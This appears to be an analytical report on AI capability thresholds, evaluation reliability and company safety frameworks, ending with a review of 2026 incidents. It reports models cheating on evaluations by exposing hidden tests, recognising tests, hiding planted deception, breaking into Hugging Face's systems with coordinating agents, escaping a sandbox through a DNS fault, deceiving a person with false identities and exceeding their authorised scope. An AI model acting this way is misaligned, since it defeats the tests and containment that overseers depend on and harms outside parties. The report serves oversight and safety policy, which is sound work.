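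Definitions of very advanced AI differ even more. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. People may disagree about where to put a threshold only because they are worried about different events.

Grabo could count about a dozen crises worth studying, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. Forecasts are a poor substitute for that record. Sarma and colleagues describe an analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. It found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

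### Evidence that belongs to the developer

American analysts never got to interview Soviet planners. AI evaluators can sometimes interview a developer's staff, but on the developer's terms. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and saw internal test scores and training data. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

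Access to unreleased models can change the measurement. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. Outsiders who made that argument would have had no evidence available to show that they were wrong.

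OpenAI had similar rights over METR's assessment of one of its models in June 2026. Its communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR (2026) reports changing no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

### Where military indicators were hard too

Military indicators have the greatest advantage in this comparison when the danger is a large army mobilising slowly. By 1959, Patton already thought warning was becoming harder, because attacks could come sooner after the decision to attack and with fewer visible preparations. A missile force on permanent alert is much like a trained model, because the visible work is finished and someone only has to decide to use it. Satellites also could not photograph intentions, and judging intentions was much of the problem in Israel in 1973 and Ukraine in 2022.

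AI evaluators do have one large advantage over military analysts. They can run a model thousands of times under controlled conditions, while analysts could not rerun a crisis to see how the Politburo would respond. But repeated testing helps only as far as people can trust the results.

### A time horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. It works like the hacking test of the invented company described earlier, but with software tasks. METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as the tasks get longer:

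log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person takes, a reflects the model's ability, and b is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b).

A model's measured time horizon depends on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set, and the results changed even though the models had not. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, while those of two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5 would have crossed a three-hour threshold on the new tasks but not on the old ones. In the lead-time formula, the shorter doubling time would lower the invented company's threshold from about 14 hours to 11.

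A model that can do nearly all the tasks is also hard to measure, because METR needs some failures to find the upper limit of its abilities. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treated anything above 16 hours as unreliable. The invented company's forty-hour threshold would have been well beyond that limit.

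In June 2026, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR tried scoring these attempts in three ways.

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
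|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, when it may only have found a quicker way. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

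METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion may well be right, but METR reached it without the measurement meant to settle the question. If the threshold for a review had been forty hours, the decision to hold one would have depended on a scoring rule.

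METR found the cheating partly reassuring, because a company that notices and reports obvious misbehaviour would probably notice worse. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. On that reasoning, a fall in the number of incidents could mean that models are behaving better or that they are hiding misbehaviour better, and reviewers can't distinguish the two with a threshold that only counts incidents.

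Equal proportional increases in an AI model's time horizon do not always represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted to that range could make progress look faster than it was. Fithian found that difficulty rose almost steadily outside the range, so the problem is smaller for thresholds of several hours, but each new set of longer tasks would need the same checks.

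Errors in the human times also affect when a model appears to cross a threshold. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people, many of them its own contacts. If these people took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would stay the same, but models would appear to cross any threshold one doubling time early, or about 131 days at the recent pace. If these people were unusually fast, models would appear to cross the threshold late, which is the more dangerous error.

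### What a harness can change

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and feeds it information. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. A threshold of 80% would have triggered a review only with the second harness.

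Which result should count depends on the purpose. A common harness is fairer for comparing companies. To find out whether a model could be dangerous, a tester should want the highest score anyone could reasonably achieve, since a skilled attacker would also build a better harness. Sarma and colleagues note that developers often report scores obtained with unusual prompts, and that outside testers often get much lower ones. This gap is a reason to distrust the developer's advertising, but in a safety assessment the lower score may be the misleading one because it may understate what the model can do.

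A model's measured capability also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. For an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked and loses little when one fails, the 89% is the more relevant figure. If a threshold doesn't specify the number of attempts, testers could report either 20% or 89% for the same model.

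Safety training can hide abilities too, because a model that refuses a dangerous request hasn't shown whether it could fulfil it. OpenAI therefore gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the finished one. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test, and ordinary prompting might not reveal this.

Tests of behaviour are also less reliable if the model can recognise them, because it may behave well in the test but differently in ordinary use. In one OpenAI training run described in 2025 research, signs that the model was aware of being tested rose from 2% of cases to 20.6%. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers planted deceptive behaviour in models, and safety training meant to remove it sometimes taught them to hide it better. Capability tests may be little affected,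 because knowing about the test doesn't make a hard problem easier.

### Faulty and worn-out tests

Some thresholds are based on tests that contain errors. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had flawed checks that reject correct solutions. If those checks rejected all of its solutions, a model that solved all 500 problems correctly would score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A threshold of 90% might therefore have selected the models that had best memorized the expected answers.

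Even a sound test stops being useful for telling models apart once most of them do well on it. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects on which human experts score around 90%. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and many later models scored in the high 80s. Sarma and colleagues, who give this example, also report that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data.

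How testers score a task can also determine how much warning they get. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its success at each step is independent of the others.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A modest improvement on each step of a task can take a model from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at the whole task. Someone who records only whole tasks might call this a sudden leap, but recording the steps would have let them anticipate it. Sarma and colleagues cite research by Rylan Schaeffer and others that found this kind of effect in language models, where several apparently sudden abilities became smooth trends when the researchers used a finer measure. So a company that wants early warning should record partial progress, even if the danger arises only when a model can do the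 whole task.

### From a test score to a real ability

Even an accurate score on a sound test may be a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, involve no cooperation with other people or AI systems, and rarely include penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion is too strong, since a test can rank models correctly even if its tasks are artificial. But a correct ranking is not enough to set a danger threshold at "forty hours", because that number must also correspond to what a model can do outside the test.

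*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often AI agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without help.

| OpenAI research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Even in October, the agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon, made in June, was 11.3 hours. The comparison is rough because the two measures cover different work and possibly different models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's measure greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

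The growing gap is reassuring only about dangers that resemble research at OpenAI. Some dangers, such as hacking, are more like METR's tasks, because a hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked and can keep trying. A measure built on tasks with checkable answers may therefore overstate a model's ability to run a research project but still be a fair guide to its ability to attack a network.

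An agent's success also depends more on the kind of work than on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing certain code for running models. Whether agents met a threshold such as "can do half of our research tasks" would therefore depend on how many tasks of each kind the company counted.

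METR has tried to include work that is harder to score. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some abilities were still improving exponentially on checkable tasks, so reviewers who saw only those results would overestimate how close AI was to doing research alone.

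Biology provides the most direct evidence on whether AI models' test scores translate into practical ability. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others could use only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the main set of tasks. Models of that time already did well on written biology tests, so a threshold based only on such tests could have triggered a review even though access to AI made no measurable difference to the main result in the laboratory.

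But the trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. Those percentages represent four and five people, too few to detect any but a very large effect. On a typical individual task, AI help made success an estimated 1.4 or so times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 (some hindrance) to 2.62 (a lot of help). The models are also old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. It would be risky to use this result to dismiss a warning about a newer model.

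People's impressions of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for such trials. In another METR experiment, described by Sarma and colleagues, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025 but believed they had been 20% faster. Later tools are much better, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company as much.

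### Making a reading strong enough to use

A company can't avoid all these problems, but it can keep any one of them from determining the result by using several measures that could fail for different reasons. It could reasonably combine a hacking test with checkable answers, a trial with human users and a count of real incidents. Three hacking benchmarks run with the same harness would be a poor combination, because a flaw in the harness could skew all three.

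Some measures can be used only when needed. Patton suggested preparing some riskier intelligence missions in advance and saving them for periods of alert. An AI company could likewise run cheap written tests on every model and wait to start a trial with novices until the scores exceed a low threshold. Because such a trial can take months, the company would have to recruit the laboratory and write the protocol beforehand, or it may get its answer too late.

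Evaluators should measure human baselines as carefully as they measure models' scores. They should report how many people took part, how experienced they were, and which tools they had. It also helps to give a comparison group the same task without the model, as Hong and colleagues did, because novices with a search engine sometimes do more than the people who set a threshold expect.

Testers can hold some tasks back so that models can't memorize the answers. Sarma and colleagues recommend questions that testers replace every month, tasks that a program generates during testing, and secret test sets with strict limits on access. But secrecy makes errors harder to find. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench because its auditors could read the problems and the checks. A secret test therefore needs a few outside inspectors who are allowed to see everything and have no stake in the score.

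The rule should also account for measurement error. A company could start a review whenever the upper end of the confidence interval reaches the threshold, even if the best estimate is lower. With a threshold of 40 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would trigger a review despite its estimate of 12 hours, because its interval extends to 66. GPT-5.6 Sol would trigger one even with its cheating scored as failure, because its interval under that scoring ends at exactly 40. Some of these reviews would turn out to be unnecessary, but the company could avoid them by running better tests, which would narrow the interval. A rule based on the best estimate gives the company little reason to improve its tests.

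Anthropic's measure of its own acceleration shows why such a rule needs to be in place early. The company set its threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. METR estimates the acceleration at about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, which puts the central estimate at the threshold. In August Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold, while Ajeya Cotra of METR thought after the investigation that they probably had. The same numbers can support either view, so the company needed to say in advance whether an unclear result would count as reaching the threshold.

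Outside replication can catch mistakes that a confidence interval doesn't cover. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored near the top of the test, so the estimate could only be narrowed to between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes, based on mathematics alone. Neither figure is precise, but their agreement makes a large error less likely. The result is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts, because earlier in 2026 the researchers behind the test had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

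Before testing a model, a company should decide the details that affect the result: which harness to use, how many attempts to allow, how to treat cheating, and what to do if the test gives no usable result. If a model scores at the top of a test's range, or its cheating spoils the score, the tester has too little information. Grabo warned analysts not to confuse a lack of information with a negative result. The safest rule is to start a review after a failed measurement, just as after a high score. Under that rule, the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would have led to a review without anyone having to choose between them.

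## How capability thresholds have worked at AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all had to apply thresholds to models they wanted to release. The record is short and comes mostly from the companies' own announcements, but it is the best evidence available on what developers do when a test result might delay a product.

### From a test result to a review

Google DeepMind has the most explicit two-step design. Its policy names Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. Because a model could reach a CCL between tests, the company designed "early warning evaluations" that leave a safety buffer.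 In version 2.0, from February 2025, each set of these evaluations has an "alert threshold" that indicates when a model may be about to reach a CCL. The company then writes a response plan based on the results and the model's intended use.

The buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level has to be fairly large. If a model's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7 times in the three months between tests. The alert threshold would then have to be at about 60% of the critical level just to cover that growth, and lower still to allow time for preparing safeguards.

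Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds Tracked Capability Levels in some fields alongside the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Google DeepMind (2025) describes broader assessments that end in an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new levels an improvement but says that the governance section lacks detail and that the company still relies on its own judgement.

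OpenAI uses two capability levels, defined in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

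Anthropic used to tie each threshold to a fixed set of protections. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that crossed certain thresholds needed "ASL-3" safeguards, meaning stronger security and filters against misuse. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since, with version 3.3 taking effect on 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). It now publishes roadmaps of safety goals and Risk Reports on all its deployed models. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

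All three companies run the tests, interpret the results and decide how to respond. Outsiders may advise, but under these policies they cannot stop a release.

### Seven decisions

The table lists the main decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI announced between May 2025 and November 2026.

| Date | Model and threshold | Who decided | Evidence | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, help with biological and similar weapons | Anthropic | Could not rule it out | ASL-3 safeguards | None, rated at launch |
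| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, High in biology | OpenAI | No definite proof, rated as a precaution | Stronger safeguards | None, rated at launch |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, High in hacking | OpenAI | Rated as a precaution | Stronger safeguards | None, rated at launch |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, possibly Critical in hacking | OpenAI | Internal tests and expert assessments | Stricter security, some internal work paused | Parts of development and release |
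| 1 September 2026 | Astra, Critical in hacking | OpenAI | Working attacks on well-protected software | Hacking abilities limited to a few testers | Released on 3 September, 27 days after the first finding |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, doubling the pace of AI progress | Anthropic | Estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times | Threshold not declared met | None known |
| 10 November 2026 | Expected future models, same threshold | Anthropic | Forecast and overall rate of progress | Disclosure to investors | Release pause announced on 30 November |

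OpenAI's model Astra is the best-documented case. OpenAI defines a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification. Even so, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

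OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence for the final rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so the company built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

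This evidence was much stronger than in the earlier cases, but OpenAI still had to judge whether it met the definition, which requires success against "many" systems. The examples it described involve a browser and an operating system, and it reasonably decided that this was enough.

Assessing the safeguards also required judgement, because OpenAI's rule is that they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. When tested with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past the model itself, although other filters might have stopped it. People could disagree about whether this is sufficient, and those who decided worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

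### Treating uncertainty as a crossing

Only one of the seven decisions, Astra's Critical rating, was based on direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. In five others, the company acted on a possibility or a forecast.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is difficult, so a company often finishes a model without clear evidence of whether it has one. Karnofsky advised companies to assume in such cases that the model may well be dangerous.

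Applying safeguards before being sure that a model is dangerous is sensible when their burden is small compared with the harm they could prevent, because even a small chance of danger then justifies them. A company that waited until it was 95% sure would go without safeguards in nearly all the cases where they were worthwhile.

The phrase "cannot rule out" does not specify a probability. Nobody can rule out a risk completely, so its meaning depends on how small a risk the company is willing to ignore. OpenAI gave no probability in August. A company could therefore apply the phrase strictly to one model and loosely to the next.

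Precautionary ratings are also hard to learn from. The two biology ratings in the table concern models from mid-2025, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from the same period, found no measurable benefit to novices on its main measure. The ratings may have been false alarms, but the trial was too small to settle this. If they were, the consequences were mostly some extra security work and some harmless biology questions that the filters blocked.

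When ruling out a threshold becomes difficult for every new model, companies can review all of them, which takes more work but spares staff from arguing about whether a review is due. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In December 2025, OpenAI was similarly assuming in its planning that new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025).

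### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic was slower to declare a crossing when the threshold concerned its own research. Version 3.0 of its policy set the threshold at AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, so version 3.1 specified the first. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Under the second reading, the company would have been far past the threshold.

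In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic did not consider its early-warning threshold met. METR, which saw a private version of the report and other internal data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

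Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Mowshowitz reports that its system card, the technical document published with a model, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. That estimate does not rule out a speed-up of 2 times. If Anthropic had applied the standard it used for biological weapons in 2025, it would probably have had to treat this threshold as crossed too.

Anthropic changed its position on the threshold within days in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through the company's filings for a planned sale of shares. In one version of the prospectus, which Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* dates to 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold,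 "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner notes that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Counting expected models also makes sense because it gives more lead time. A sustained change of pace shows up only after several models, when the faster research is already well under way. METR's estimate of the acceleration, for example, rested on about a year of test scores.

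If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, however, 118 days passed between 15 July and Anthropic's determination. The determination also coincided with a share sale, and companies that mislead investors in a sale can be sued. That risk gave Anthropic a reason for caution that its safety policy does not provide, but no one outside the company can tell whether the sale affected the timing.

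Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also make it hard for outsiders to check the underlying evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but the public still cannot examine the indicator most relevant to the pace of AI progress.

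On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was acting to meet a higher standard (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

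The pause came 20 days after Anthropic declared the threshold met, but the threshold may not have caused it. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. In October the company also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### The abandoned pause pledge

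Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months before this pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the earlier policy as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The policy's text was somewhat looser, because if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it could reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were ready.

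Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its AI safety policy in February 2026. One was competition; an executive told TIME magazine that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The other was that the thresholds had not worked as expected. According to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, two years of using the policy had shown how hard it was to determine when a model crossed a threshold. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

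Karnofsky, whose papers had argued for if-then commitments, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the policy was binding. His defense fits his earlier advice that commitments should include an escape clause.

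A critic replying to the same post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him otherwise, and that in almost every conversation he had with them on the subject, they had called the policy an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. The criticism continued in the autumn. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) covers an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the revised policy among his reasons for doubting the company. Amodei answered with examples of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model.

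Rivals could well have overtaken a company that stopped alone, and a promise that nobody expects the company to keep gives false reassurance. But the threat of competition was already obvious when Anthropic wrote the pledge in 2023. Competition has become fiercer as the thresholds have come closer, which is when a commitment made in advance is supposed to help. The November pause shows that Anthropic can still stop without a pledge, but the company then decides when a pause starts, what it covers and when it ends.

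The pledge was the most prominent of several revisions. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days late. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. At the same time, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. The longer interval calls for a larger buffer, because a time horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed them to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, which it called a minor revision.

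OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, warned that the company had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had to work out much of that response in August 2026, when Astra was already running on its computers.

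### A grade for twelve frameworks

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could do much better by using practices that already exist.

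The scores were low on several things that a triggered review needs. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without defining them. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers not already on their lists. Many used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision. Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification. They also found that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

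The graders all worked at SaferAI, which rates AI companies, and based the criteria on a risk-management framework that some of them had helped write. They checked whether a commitment appeared in the document, not whether the company kept it, so a company could score well and behave badly, or the reverse. Some of the frameworks have since changed, and Anthropic's top score was for a policy that it replaced two months later.

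In its newest procedures, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI describes a safety review before each move from research to internal use and then to public release. But it writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an outside reader still can't tell when such a review is compulsory.

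### The Hugging Face intrusion and the pauses

Incidents stopped more work at OpenAI than its capability thresholds had. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. They carried out more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, according to Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an article by a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its technical report. METR's investigation found that some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

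Once it knew, OpenAI quickly stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

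OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident led to the two-week pause and Astra's hacking ability led to the strictest security rules. The causes partly overlap, because OpenAI was dealing with Astra's possible Critical rating at the same time as the incident.

A second incident followed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a fault in DNS, the internet's address system, to get online from a closed environment. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back to meet its safety standards.

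The GPT-6.1 decision differed from the others because a behavioural test stopped the release, rather than a capability test or an accident. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, and this case suggests that companies also need thresholds for what it tends to do. However, behavioural tests are less reliable if the model can recognise them.

Incidents are harder to dismiss than test scores. An engineer can question whether a test is realistic, but not whether the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. However, a review triggered by an incident comes too late to prevent that incident, and it can prevent the next one only if the first is small enough to survive.

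Under one of OpenAI's new rules, monitors alert the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if no one has proved that it is dangerous. The burden of pausing is limited because a paused run can restart. Monitoring is a greater burden, requiring roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched.

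### The incidents on a common scale

The following results come from applying the Institute for Security and Technology's scale for loss of control, which runs from 0 to 5, to the events of 2026.

| Event | Indicators present | Level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Unauthorised access, pursuit of a goal other than the assigned task | 3, or 4 if the break-in counts as measurable harm |
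| An Anthropic agent tries to plant malicious code, using false identities to deceive a person | Deception, manipulation, unauthorised access | 2 as an isolated incident, 4 by the number of indicators |
| A model in training reaches the internet through a DNS fault | Unauthorised access | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its scope in internal tests | Unauthorised action | 1 |

Together, the events reach at least level 3, because similar incidents occurred repeatedly at two companies within a few months. The false identities and the harm to Hugging Face are arguments for level 4. The events do not reach level 5, because people contained each incident and none caused large-scale damage.

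The scores for individual events are less certain than the overall score. The scale reserves level 1 for indications that appear only in research or controlled tests. The Hugging Face agents were taking a test, but they also broke into a real company. The incident would score 1 if judged by where it began and 3 or 4 if judged by where it ended. A revised scale should state that anything affecting outsiders counts as real use.

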